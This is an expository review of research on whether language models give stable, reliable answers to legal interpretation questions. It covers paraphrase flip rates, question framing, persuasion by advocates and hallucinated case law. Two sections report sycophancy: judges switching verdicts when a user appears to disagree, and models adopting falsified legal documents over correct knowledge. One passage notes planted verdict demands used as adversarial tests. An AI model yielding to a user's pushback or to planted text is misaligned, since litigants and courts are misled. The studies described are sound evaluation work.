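Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) used far more wordings to estimate such a rate. He took five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. He concluded that models' judgments are highly sensitive to how the question is phrased, which model is used, and how the model's output is turned into a judgment.

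Choi scored answers by their relative probability and by the confidence figure a model output when prompted for one. Relative probability compares the first-token probabilities of the two possible answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the relative probability of "yes" is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. For each dispute, Choi reported how widely the scores varied across the 2,000 paraphrases.

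Dispersion does not show how often rewording changes the winner. If the scores in a dispute range from 0.55 to 0.95, the same party wins on every wording, but if they range only from 0.48 to 0.52, the winner depends on the wording.

Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, used Choi's published figures to estimate flip rates for one of his models, GPT-4.1. Their results are ranges, because summary figures limit the number of flips without fixing it. (If 97.5% of the scores in a dispute lie above 0.5, for example, at most 2.5% of the paraphrases can favor the other side.)

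| Dispute | Share of 2,000 paraphrases on which GPT-4.1's verdict flips |
|---|---|
| Most stable | at most 1.8% |
| Next | at most 3.0% |
| Next | 2% to 9% |
| The two least stable | 28% to 52%, and 31% to 47% |

If the five disputes count equally, the average flip rate is between 12% and 23%, but no single dispute is known to have a rate in that range. Rewording seldom changed the answer in three of them, while in the other two the answers split almost evenly, which is close to the most they could vary. Arbel and Hoffman note that all five come from the most contested questions that reach appellate courts, so those splits may reflect how close the questions are. They also reply that the people in Choi's study disagreed with one another about as much as the models varied.

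Arbel and Hoffman have a stake in the outcome because Choi's study criticizes their proposal, and they have kept their calculation on file rather than publishing it. But their distinction between dispersion and flips is sound, and it changes the meaning of Choi's results. It helps a judge who asks in good faith more than it helps the judge's critics or the losing party. A flip rate of 1.8% would still mean that 36 of the 2,000 wordings changed the answer, and a lawyer who can generate paraphrases as easily as Choi did could pick one of those.

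Some of the flips may also be legitimate, because a paraphrase that alters the legal question may call for a different answer. According to *Prompting from the bench*, Choi's machine-written paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many of the 10,000 paraphrases altered the legal question.

### The two scoring methods disagree

Arbel and Hoffman's most damaging observation is that the measured instability depends on the scoring method. In the third of Choi's disputes, the verdict flips on at least 28% of the paraphrases when scored by relative probability, but on at most 3.5% when scored by the models' stated confidence. The question and the paraphrases are the same, so at least one of the two methods is a poor measure of how stable the models' views are.

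The methods measure different things. In one of the case studies in *Generative Interpretation*, ChatGPT wrote that a policy was 90% likely to cover a burglary. Grimmelmann and colleagues looked at the probabilities behind that reply and found that the model had about a 54% chance of writing "90%" at that point, which is not an estimate of how likely the policy was to cover the burglary.

Both first-token scoring and stated confidence could be misleading. Arbel and Hoffman object to first-token scoring because it may not match what a model would go on to write, and they cite a 2024 study in which the two disagreed more than 60% of the time. Stated confidence may look more stable than it should. When Grimmelmann and colleagues had GPT-3.5 complete a rating out of 100 with no information about what it was rating, it gave 50, 0, 10, 90 or 60 nearly half the time. A model that defaults to a few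 round numbers will often give the same rating however the question is worded. A better test would record which party the model favors after it writes out its analysis of each paraphrase, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did for repeated identical questions.

Arbel and Hoffman report other evidence of robustness. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts, described an event that would bring the term into play, and asked models to predict what the contract provided. The models were right 88% of the time, and their answers stayed consistent across models and prompt wordings. When the term was unusual for the market, accuracy fell to about 60%. The experiment shows that prompt wording can matter little when the rest of a contract points clearly to one answer. In disputes that reach an appeals court, both sides can often find support in the text, so the results from Choi's two least stable disputes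 are more relevant there.

### Nine ways to ask about a damaged GPS

*Prompting from the bench* covers many more questions than Choi but uses far fewer wordings, all written by people following a fixed pattern. Its 138 items come from 46 real insurance scenarios. In one, Steve's car policy covers damage to the car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and a minor accident damages the GPS system in his car. The question tells the model to consider how ordinary speakers of English would understand "accessory", and then asks, in one of nine forms, whether Steve has coverage.

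The researchers gave 15 models every item in all nine forms. They added up the probabilities of "yes" and its variants as the first word, did the same for "no", and took the answer with the larger total as the model's judgment. For the multiple-choice forms, they compared the probabilities of the options. Because no words were drawn at random, differences between forms should come almost entirely from the wording. For each model and item, they then found the majority judgment across the nine forms and counted how often each form produced a different one.

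| Question about Steve | Reply that means he is covered | Disagreed with the majority, of 2,070 |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | Yes | 188 (9%) |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | Yes | 275 (13%) |
| Is he not covered, yes or no? | No | 489 (24%) |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | Yes | 501 (24%) |
| Do you agree that he is not covered? | No | 1,045 (50%) |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | No | 1,256 (61%) |
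| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | Yes | 918 (44%) |
| Options: A. Covered. B. Not covered. | A | 809 (39%) |
| Options: A. Not covered. B. Covered. | B | 493 (24%) |

All nine forms produced the same judgment in only 9 of the 2,070 pairings of a model with an item (15 models and 138 items). Nine coin tosses all land the same way once in 256 tries on average, which would be about eight times in 2,070.

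The models were not answering at random, however. A model that always replied "yes" or "A", whatever the question, would split five to four on every item, because that reply means "covered" in five of the forms and "not covered" in the other four. Always replying "no" or "A" would also produce a five-to-four split. The smallest instruction-tuned model in the study (one given additional training in following requests) was a version of Meta's Llama with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It split five to four on 129 of the 138 items, but answered "covered" on all 138 when asked in the plainest form.

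Five other models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 items when the question was in its plainest form. The researchers compare such models to stopped clocks. These models' inconsistency across the nine forms is weak evidence about the meaning of "accessory", because there is no evidence that their answers depended on that meaning.

### How much depends on awkward questions

Few judges would ask a chatbot whether it disagrees that Steve is not covered, and the researchers acknowledge that people also find this form difficult. The people whose answers they used for comparison never saw the nine versions, so we don't know how often people would contradict themselves across them.

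Three of the forms with "agree" or "disagree" and one of the multiple-choice forms account for 67% of the minority judgments. Answers to "Do you disagree that he is covered?" differed from the majority 61% of the time, more often than random answers would. Many models probably misunderstood the question, either answering as if the word "disagree" were absent or giving their usual reply regardless. A judge can avoid most of these misunderstandings by wording the question plainly.

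But avoiding these four forms doesn't remove the problem. The models answered the remaining five consistently only 33% of the time, though this is much better than the roughly 6% expected from coin tosses. One of the five contains the word "not", and another is a multiple-choice question.

The mildest change was to replace "yes or no" with "no or yes". The published counts don't show directly how often this reversed a judgment, but they limit the possible range. The two forms conflict whenever exactly one of them is in the minority. One form was in the minority 188 times and the other 275 times, so they conflicted in at least 87 and at most 463 of the 2,070 combinations, or between 4% and 22%. For changes this small, the rate at which a lawyer's realistic choice of wording would reverse a judgment is probably closer to this range than to the near-total inconsistency of the headline result.

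### How much depends on weak models

Newsom's argument rests on the amount of text used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which models learn to predict the next word. To test that argument, the researchers deliberately chose mostly weak models, which had received only pretraining or pretraining followed by instruction tuning. They included GPT-4 as an example of a commercial model with further training, and GPT-2, from 2019, as an example of a small model.

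One can compare models using the published counts by calculating, for each item, the share of the nine forms that agree with the model's own majority answer, then averaging over the items. This measure is like stability, but it compares wordings instead of repeated runs.

| Model | Average agreement with its own majority | Items on which at least 8 of 9 forms agree, of 138 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82% | 68 |
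| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 77% | 34 |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 71% | 2 |
| Llama 70B, pretraining only | 67% | 1 |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 56% | 0 |
| Nine coin tosses | 64% | about 5 |

GPT-4 was the most consistent of the 15 models. It produced five of the nine unanimous results, and on another 63 items only one form of the question produced a different answer. The double negative, "Do you disagree that he is not covered?", moved its probabilities furthest from those for the plain question, so GPT-4 would probably be even more consistent on the questions that judges actually ask. Size alone does not explain the ranking, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama was more consistent than the 70-billion-parameter one. However, the smaller model answered "not covered" to all 138 items in the plainest form, and a model with so strong a leaning can be consistent even if the facts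 have little effect on its answers.

The study is therefore good evidence against the claim that pretraining on a vast amount of text is enough to make a model a reliable guide to ordinary meaning. It is much weaker evidence about the chatbots that lawyers use now. *Prompting from the bench* describes a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Sense and Sensitivity*, which used fewer wordings of similar items. In the follow-up, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not track people's answers well.

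This result fits the idea that reasoning lets a model work out what "disagree that he is not covered" means before answering. Reasoning may not help with every kind of legal question. *Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including some reasoning models, on constitutional arguments and found that logically irrelevant features of an argument heavily influenced the models' judgments of it. Over 196,000 evaluations, the models gave the correct label less than 70% of the time. The open-weight reasoning models did worse than some mid-sized models that did not reason. These figures measure errors, not flips, but a model that responds to irrelevant features of an argument is also likely to respond to irrelevant changes in a question.

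### How much depends on first-token scoring

*Prompting from the bench* uses the kind of scoring that Arbel and Hoffman criticize in Choi. Anticipating the objection, its researchers ended questions with a cue such as "Final answer is:", which they had found makes models begin with the answer, and compared their scores with the models' written replies. Of 1,242 replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, 14 appeared to state a judgment in words where the question called for a letter. A mismatch in about 1% of replies can't explain why nearly every item produced conflicting judgments.

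The check doesn't address the objection that a model forced to reply at once can't reason first. A judge who asks about a policy would normally get several paragraphs of reasoning, and the GPT-5 result suggests that reasoning helps on balance. Nobody has reported how often GPT-4's and the Llama models' answers to the nine forms would conflict if the models wrote out their analysis first.

A model may rank the items sensibly but still favor one answer when the question is worded a particular way. When *Prompting from the bench* asked the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama whether it agreed that the policyholder was not covered, nearly every judgment was "not covered". Yet the model's probabilities still varied somewhat with the share of people who favored coverage. Much of the conflict between wordings could come from such biases. A researcher who knew the size of each bias could correct for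 it, but a judge who sees only "yes" or "no" could not.

### Consistent answers and ordinary readers

To see whether the models' judgments reflected ordinary understanding, the researchers compared them with answers from more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States, about 30 for each item. They used R², the share of the variation in people's answers explained by a straight line based on the model's probabilities. GPT-4 reached 0.60 on the plainest form, the best result for any model on any form. The tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.52, and no other model exceeded 0.27.

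GPT-4's probabilities matched the majority human answer on 83% of the items, with a cutoff chosen by looking at the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched it on 61%. GPT-4 failed on an item about Belinda, a sculptor who filled her bathtub with paint. The tub cracked, and the paint leaked through the floor. Her policy covered a sudden flow of water from "an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17% of people thought the damage was covered.

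The fit also depended on the form of the question. For the tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama, R² was 0.52 on the plainest form. On another form the relationship reversed, and the model leaned further against coverage on the items where more people favored it. A court that validated a model against a survey using one wording could not assume that the result would hold for another wording.

### Irrelevant remarks and changes over time

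Irrelevant remarks around a question can also affect a model's answer. According to Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, Carissa Chen, then a fellow in a program at the school, put 100 interpretation questions from past legal disputes to 16 commercial models. She ran more than 800,000 queries, an average of at least 500 per model and question. She found that telling a model that red is the best color in the world influenced its answer to whether a tomato is a vegetable. She also found that the same commercial model could answer an identical question differently a few months later.

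The study's scale could make it the most informative one on rewording, but Harvard Law School's account gives no flip rates. Without them, we can't tell how often a remark about red reverses an answer, or whether the questions it affects were already close. A model may also treat a remark about colors as a hint that the tomato's color matters, in which case the remark is less irrelevant than it appears.

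Newsom, who spoke on the same panel as Chen, said he would not want judges to ask ChatGPT for "the answer to the question presented in the case." This is a narrower use than he made of it in *Snell*, where he asked whether installing the trampoline was landscaping. Joel Erickson, who helped Chen design her experiment, agreed that researchers should also test the more general questions Newsom prefers, such as requests for a definition, but he expected to find similar inconsistency. Grimmelmann and colleagues' reconstruction of the *Snell* conversation gives some support to both views. The definitions of "landscaping" were much alike, as Newsom would expect, but small differences between them were enough to change the probability that the model would count the trampoline as landscaping.

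Chen suggests, more modestly, that when many models give the same answer across different wordings and conditions, as they do when asked whether a car is a vehicle, their agreement may help identify cases where the ordinary meaning is clear. GPT-4.1's near-unanimity on two of Choi's five disputes could be a similar sign. But agreement is informative only if it results from what the words mean. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet also gave the same answer about the Famiglios' prenuptial agreement, with more than 90% on the same option each time, because both tended to choose whichever option came first.

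## Rewording, reordering and reframing whole cases

Deciding a case requires applying a clause to the facts as well as interpreting it, so a request for a verdict can vary in more ways than a question about a single word. The facts may come in a different order, an irrelevant detail may be added, or one side may have a better lawyer. Some changes to a case should alter the outcome, so a count of changed verdicts means little until someone decides which changes should matter.

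### Which changes should alter a verdict

In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) sort changes to a criminal case into two groups. The verdict should stay the same if a change leaves the material facts and the applicable law alone, but should change accordingly if it alters something on which the outcome legally depends.

| Should leave the verdict alone | Should alter it |
|---|---|
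| Telling the same facts in other words or another order | Moving the amount stolen across a statutory threshold |
| Changing the defendant's gender, wealth or ethnicity | Making an intentional injury a negligent one |
| Citing a similar statute that does not apply | Changing the facts so that a theft becomes a fraud |
| Adding emotional language or an irrelevant expert opinion | Adding self-defense |

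Classifying a change as material or irrelevant takes legal judgment. The scheme treats recidivism as material and a defendant's unrelated past behavior as irrelevant, so an old conviction could be either, depending on what it was for.

Irrelevant and material changes need separate scores, because neither score alone can show that a model responds to the law. Invariance is the share of irrelevant changes after which the model's answer stays the same, and change alignment is the share of material changes after which it changes. A model that named the same statute in every case would score 1 on invariance and 0 on change alignment, while one that picked statutes at random from a long code would score near 0 on invariance and near 1 on change alignment.

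Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on Chinese criminal cases, asking which statutes applied. The model scored 0.74 on change alignment and 0.06 on invariance. Taking the definitions literally, it changed its answer in 94% of the cases where the answer should have stayed the same, and in 74% of the cases where it should have changed.

The 94% is not a rate for ordinary rewording, however. The irrelevant changes in this test were attacks, such as misleading legal references and planted demands for a particular verdict. The answer was also a list of statutes, and a list that gains or loses one article counts as changed even if the main charge stays the same. The main results include no rerun of the unaltered cases, so some of the changes may be due to chance. The low score is good evidence that hostile text can disturb GPT-5.2's reading of a case. It says little about what happens when a clerk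 retypes the facts in a different style. (The researchers' own system, which checks statutes with a logic solver, reached 0.26.)

### Swapping the law to interpret a paraphrase rate

Suppose a model changes 14% of its verdicts when someone rewords the question. It could be applying the law carefully and changing its verdict only in a few close cases, or it could be finding a violation in nearly every case, whatever the question, so that rewording rarely changes its verdict. To tell which, we need to know how often its verdict changes when the law changes.

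Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, measured both rates on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They gave a model the facts of a case and asked whether the state had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Then they reworded the question without changing its meaning. Separately, they kept the same facts but asked about Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. In their example, prison staff read a detainee's private medical letters without consent, which plausibly violates Article 8 but has no obvious connection to Article 3.

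| Model | Verdicts changed by a paraphrase | Verdicts changed by swapping the article |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 13.8% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.3% | 58.6% |

Every model changed its verdict at least twice as often when the article changed as when only the wording did. So the models were responding to the legal question to some extent, and ignoring it doesn't explain their paraphrase rates. But those rates are high compared with the effect of changing the article. For Qwen3-14B, a harmless rewording changed nearly half as many verdicts as switching to a different article of the Convention did.

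A perfect model would keep some verdicts when the article changes, because the same facts may violate both articles or neither. Each model's sample had fifteen cases with a violation of Article 8 and fifteen without. If none of the thirty involved a violation of Article 3, a perfect model would change exactly half of its verdicts. Rates of 31% to 59% look better against 50% than against 100%, although a model could reach 50% by changing the wrong verdicts.

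Sadhu and colleagues dealt with this by separately examining the cases where the correct answers differ. The clearest results come from confidentiality agreements, where they asked whether each contract imposed one obligation and whether it imposed another. In twelve of the thirty contracts the two questions had different correct answers, so a perfect model would change its answer every time. The models changed their answers in 50% to 67% of these twelve contracts and gave the same answer to both questions in the rest.

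When the researchers also asked about a placeholder provision with no legal standing, 10.0% to 51.7% of the human rights verdicts changed. Some of those changes were correct too, because "no violation" is the sensible answer to a question about a provision that doesn't exist, so the paraphrase is the better baseline for noise.

All of these rates are rough. Qwen3-14B's 13.8% and 31.0% correspond to four and nine verdicts out of 29, and the 95% interval for the 31.0% rate runs from 13.8% to 48.3%. The models are also small by current standards. The comparison is still worth copying because it needs only one more question per case.

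### Questions that suggest their own answer

People seldom ask legal questions neutrally. A client who believes a shop has cheated them is likely to ask, "This is a consumer issue, right?" *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested how such hints affect nine open-weight models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters.

In one of their examples, a person wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the action. The correct category is "courts", because the question is about procedure. The researchers kept the story the same and asked for the category neutrally, then in versions that suggested either the right category or a wrong one, such as "consumer".

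On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55% to 62% of the time without a hint. Accuracy was between 70% and 90% with hints toward the right answer, and between 48% and 62% with hints toward a wrong one. These averages combine several kinds of hint. The effect is clearer when the question names a category without giving a reason for it.

| Model | Accuracy when the question names the right answer | Accuracy when it names a wrong answer | Difference |
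|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 60 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 34 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 6 points |

Mistral 7B mostly agreed with whatever the question suggested. The largest model was much less influenced by such suggestions, but it was no more accurate overall than several others. These results cover law, medicine and finance combined, and 200 of the 500 stories were legal.

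Kim and colleagues also report that no model answered every yes-or-no version of any story correctly. This is a strict standard, because each story had about 63 such versions. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 63 correctly only about 4% of the time. Many versions were also awkwardly worded. For example, people might disagree about what a bare "no" means in reply to "This is not a courts question, correct?"

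Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For the story about the closed branch, one version of the question is whether this is a courts question "based on the user's dissatisfaction with a store that closed permanently". The expected answer is no because the reason is a bad one, but a sensible lawyer might answer yes because the story does raise a courts question. The multiple-choice results are therefore more trustworthy than the score of zero.

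A judge should not yield to a hint that contains no fact or argument, and a person who is wrong about their problem most needs a correct answer. However, the models had to answer immediately in a few tokens, and Kim and colleagues leave reasoning and commercial models to later work.

### When an advocate changes the judge's mind

Courts are supposed to respond to reasons, and an argument, unlike a hint, offers one. A party's right to a hearing would be pointless if nothing the party said could affect the result. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) observe that a judge must therefore be open to persuasion, but should not decide cases by the skill of the advocates.

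The study tested 20 judge configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) on 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The American cases come from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection. Four models wrote arguments of up to 300 words for each side. In every trial, the judge received the facts, the legal question, and one argument for each party, with the two arguments written by different models.

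The advocates were assigned to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the judge ignored the quality of the arguments. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of trials on average, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. Chance could explain part of the lowest average, because the measure counts any departure from an even split as persuasion. With about 100 trials per pair, the luckier advocate would win about 54% by chance alone.

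GPT-5.1 usually beats GPT-4o in front of a model judge. This may not be a fault, because the judge should favor GPT-5.1 if it finds better legal points. There is some evidence that model judges do respond to better points. Suttle and Lillis had model advocates argue against copies of themselves and gave one copy a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by a small margin.

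Other results are harder to defend. All four Qwen configurations favored the advocate who made more separate points, while both Gemini 3 Pro configurations favored the one who made fewer. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments both rated GPT-5.1 highest. The model judges consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The graduates are an uncertain standard, however, because they agreed on which argument was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs.

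A model that is hard to persuade may still be poor at weighing arguments. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was among the least persuadable judges, yet reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed its verdict in 58% of trials. This suggests that it could hardly tell a strong argument from a weak one.

Reversing the order is a cleaner test than changing the advocate, because it adds no reasons. Across the 20 configurations, it changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials. To see how much of this was chance, Suttle and Lillis measured each judge's stability with no arguments presented. The third column of the table below gives the highest rate at which two runs would conflict by chance, calculated from that stability.

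The last two columns come from another experiment. The judge first decided a case without arguments. Then it received GPT-5.1's argument for the losing side, either in a fresh conversation or as a reply to its own verdict.

| Judge | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Most that chance would explain | Switches after a one-sided argument in a fresh conversation | Switches after the same kind of argument as a reply to its verdict |
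|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 15% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 13% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer reasoning | 18% | 6% | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 22% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, with reasoning | 24% | 21% | 74% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 11% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 40% | 82% | 77% |

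The order of the arguments may not have mattered for Gemini 3.1 Pro and four other configurations, including GPT-5.1 with low reasoning. Order clearly had an effect beyond chance for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B. The comparison isn't exact, since a judge may be more or less stable once it has arguments to read. All of these trials also paired the strongest advocate with the weakest, and order might matter more between equally strong advocates.

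The two right-hand columns help to distinguish judging an argument from deferring to the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched its verdict 11% of the time when it saw an argument against that verdict in a fresh conversation, and 55% of the time when the argument came as a reply to its own answer. The arguments came from the same advocate and concerned the same cases, so their quality can't explain the difference. The change was that a user now appeared to disagree. A model's tendency to go along with its user is called sycophancy, and it is a fault in a judge. The GPT-5.1 judge switched slightly less often when the argument came as a reply.

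Suttle and Lillis think that giving a model arguments from both sides largely neutralizes sycophancy, because there is no single user to please. That gives courts and lawyers a practical reason to show a model both briefs, since a lawyer learns little about the case by arguing with a chatbot until it agrees.

Andrew Coan and Harry Surden reported an early version of the problem in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), where they found that chatbots' answers to constitutional questions were highly sensitive to counterarguments. Deciding when a model is wrong to yield is harder in constitutional law, because a counterargument may challenge the method of interpretation as well as the result. A human judge might reasonably give up a conclusion after hearing that it conflicts with the history of a clause. But a judge who switched between original meaning and evolving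 values from case to case, depending on who objected last, would have no method. One reversal isn't enough to tell which kind of judge the model resembles. A better test would give the model the opposite counterargument next and see whether it switched back.

### False law in the file

Courts also rely on lawyers to supply the law accurately. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false legal text. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union acts affect one another, such as whether one regulation repeals another or extends its validity. Seven models answered without documents, then with the real documents, and then with subtly falsified ones. The falsified versions might change the date a rule took effect or add an exception, but none stated the wrong answer outright. The instructions allowed the models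 to disregard misleading material.

| Model | No documents | Real documents | Falsified documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

With the falsified documents, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so the documents were leading them to particular wrong answers. Falsifying a small share of the passages caused most of the drop. GPT-OSS 20B scored 88.4% with the real documents and about 36% when only a fifth of the passages were false.

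Much of this behavior, which Molfetta and colleagues call sycophancy, resembles ordinary adjudication. They designed the questions so that nobody could answer them properly without the documents. If a regulation in the file gives 2021 as its effective date, a judge with no other source would decide the case using that date. In Chen and colleagues' terms, a changed effective date is a material change if true and an irrelevant one if false, and a reader may be unable to tell which from the document alone.

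The first column supports calling it a fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory, so it must have abandoned many correct answers when it read the false text. A careful lawyer who remembered the law differently would at least point out the conflict. A model can't do that on a multiple-choice test, so the results don't show whether these models would have done so in a written answer.

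Molfetta and colleagues also argue that larger models are more easily misled. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest, held up best against the false documents. But it also made the least use of the real ones, so part of its resistance may come from reading the documents less closely. The weakness also appears outside law. On medical questions with falsified context, five of the seven models scored between 11% and 19%, while the two GPT-OSS models stayed above 50%.

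An outdated regulation is a greater danger to a litigant than a forged one. A search tool that retrieves a repealed provision gives the model a text that looks authoritative and was once in force. Two parties with the same claim could then get different answers because their searches returned different versions of the law.

### Small effects where there is one right answer

In some tests, wording and order hardly matter. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 past questions from the Law School Admission Test, which American law schools use to select students. The models answered under three sets of instructions. One simply asked for the answer, another told the model to act as an expert instructor and eliminate the wrong options one by one, and the third asked for only a letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between the three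 sets. GPT-5, for example, scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%.

Ku then shuffled the answer options. This changed whether GPT-5 was right on 5 of the 1,037 questions, or 0.5%. The figure was below 7% for all six larger models, but 25% for a small model with 8 billion parameters and 30% for one with 7 billion. Much of this is probably chance, since the two small models gave the same answer to five identical requests on fewer than half of the questions, while the five strongest models did so on more than 90%.

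These results are good evidence that a strong reasoning model can ignore irrelevant features of a question, but its reading of a disputed case may still be unstable. LSAT questions require no legal knowledge and have one right answer, which the best models nearly always find, so their answers have little room to change. A model that scores 98.8% with the options in one order and 98.7% in another can give different answers on at most 2.5% of questions. This limit does not apply to appeals that split the judges, where a model's answers could change more often.

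Results were similar on a test of legal knowledge. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) used 400 questions from the exam for candidates to Ukraine's appellate courts and introduced them with five different instructions. Across the five instructions, accuracy varied by half a percentage point for GPT-5.6, 2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3.7 points for Amazon's Nova Pro.

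These are differences in total scores, which can stay about the same even when individual answers change. One of Ku's small models scored 56.7% before the shuffle and 57.5% after it, although 308 of its answers switched between right and wrong. GPT-5.6 scored about 96% under every instruction, so few of its answers can have changed, but Nova Pro scored about 58%, and many of its answers could have changed without moving the total. In both studies, the researchers reworded only the instructions around the questions, so neither study tested the effect of retelling the facts.

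Another of Ovcharov's experiments suggests why order matters much more in some studies than in others. He showed the models only the four answer options, without the question, and varied the position of the correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it 12% of the time when it came first and 65% of the time when it came last. Without the question, the model had little basis for choosing, so its tendency to pick the last option decided many of its answers. The two sides of a split appeal have arguments of similar strength, so the merits may give a model almost as little basis for choosing, and a small preference for one position or phrasing could then decide the winner.

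## Legal hallucination rates and contradictions between answers

Many legal questions, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion, have an answer that anyone can look up. If a model answers one of these differently on two runs, at least one of the answers is false. Researchers have used such contradictions to detect legal hallucinations they could not quickly check, but this method misses any false answer that a model gives every time.

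### An audit of 15,000 federal cases

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic audit of legal hallucination. It tested four models, all now long out of date, on 5,000 cases drawn at random from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the Courts of Appeals, and the district courts, where most federal lawsuits begin. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024), the researchers' summary of an early version, reports more than 200,000 queries each to GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2. The researchers added GPT-4 later.

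The audit had fourteen tasks, and the researchers could check the answers to nine of them against existing databases of case records. On these nine tasks, GPT-4 was wrong 58% of the time, GPT-3.5 69%, PaLM 2 72% and Llama 2 88%. The rates depended heavily on the task and the court.

| Question about a case | False answers, Supreme Court | False answers, Courts of Appeals | False answers, district courts |
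|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| What is its citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| Who wrote the main opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is one earlier case that it cites? | 83% | 96% | 93% |
| Did the court affirm or reverse? | 45% | 50% | not asked |

GPT-4 always recognized Supreme Court cases as such because the question included the citation, which named a series that contains only Supreme Court decisions. For lower-court cases, it had to pick one of 13 appeals courts or 94 district courts. It did about as well as random guessing when asked whether a court had affirmed or reversed.

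The falling error rate for citations is misleading because Dahl and colleagues don't count a refusal to answer as a hallucination. GPT-4 declined to give a citation for 73% of the district court cases and gave a wrong one for 27%, so nearly every citation it gave was wrong.

The sample covers two centuries and gives obscure cases the same weight as famous ones, so these figures don't measure how often a working lawyer would have received a false answer. Among Supreme Court cases, errors fell sharply for the most prominent tenth or so, which lawyers ask about most. But few litigants reach the Supreme Court, and someone with a case in a district court may need to know that court's earlier decisions.

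### Counting contradictions when there is no answer key

No database listed the right answers for the other five tasks, such as stating a case's central holding (the legal principle it established), so Dahl and colleagues asked each question twice at a temperature of 1 and had GPT-4 judge whether the two answers contradicted each other. They used 100 cases from each level of court. This method assumes that a model will nearly always repeat an answer it has learned, and that its answers will vary if it hasn't learned one.

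GPT-4 was a reasonable judge of contradictions. Two of the researchers labeled 100 pairs themselves and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.87 between GPT-4 and one researcher, 0.77 between GPT-4 and the other, and 0.79 between the two researchers.

GPT-4's statements of a case's central holding contradicted each other in 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals court cases and 77% of district court cases. For questions about what happened in a case after the decision, the rate for Supreme Court cases was only 8%. But GPT-4 usually answered that the litigation had ended with the decision, although the Supreme Court sends many cases back to a lower court. The test missed these errors because identical false answers don't contradict each other.

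The size of the undercount depends on how a model's errors are distributed. If a model gives the true answer with probability c and mutually contradictory false answers with probabilities f₁, f₂ and so on, two runs contradict each other with probability 1 − (c² + f₁² + f₂² + ...).

| How the model answers | Share of answers that are false | Share of pairs that contradict |
|---|---|---|
| The same false answer every time | 100% | 0% |
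| One false answer 90% of the time, otherwise the truth | 90% | 18% |
| One false answer half the time, otherwise the truth | 50% | 50% |
| A new false answer half the time, otherwise the truth | 50% | 75% |

Dahl and colleagues call the contradiction rate a lower bound on the hallucination rate, but in the last row it is higher than the share of false answers. The contradiction rate is instead a lower bound on the share of questions for which at least one of the two answers is false. A contradictory pair may contain only one false answer, so a contradiction rate of 60% guarantees that at least 30% of individual answers are false.

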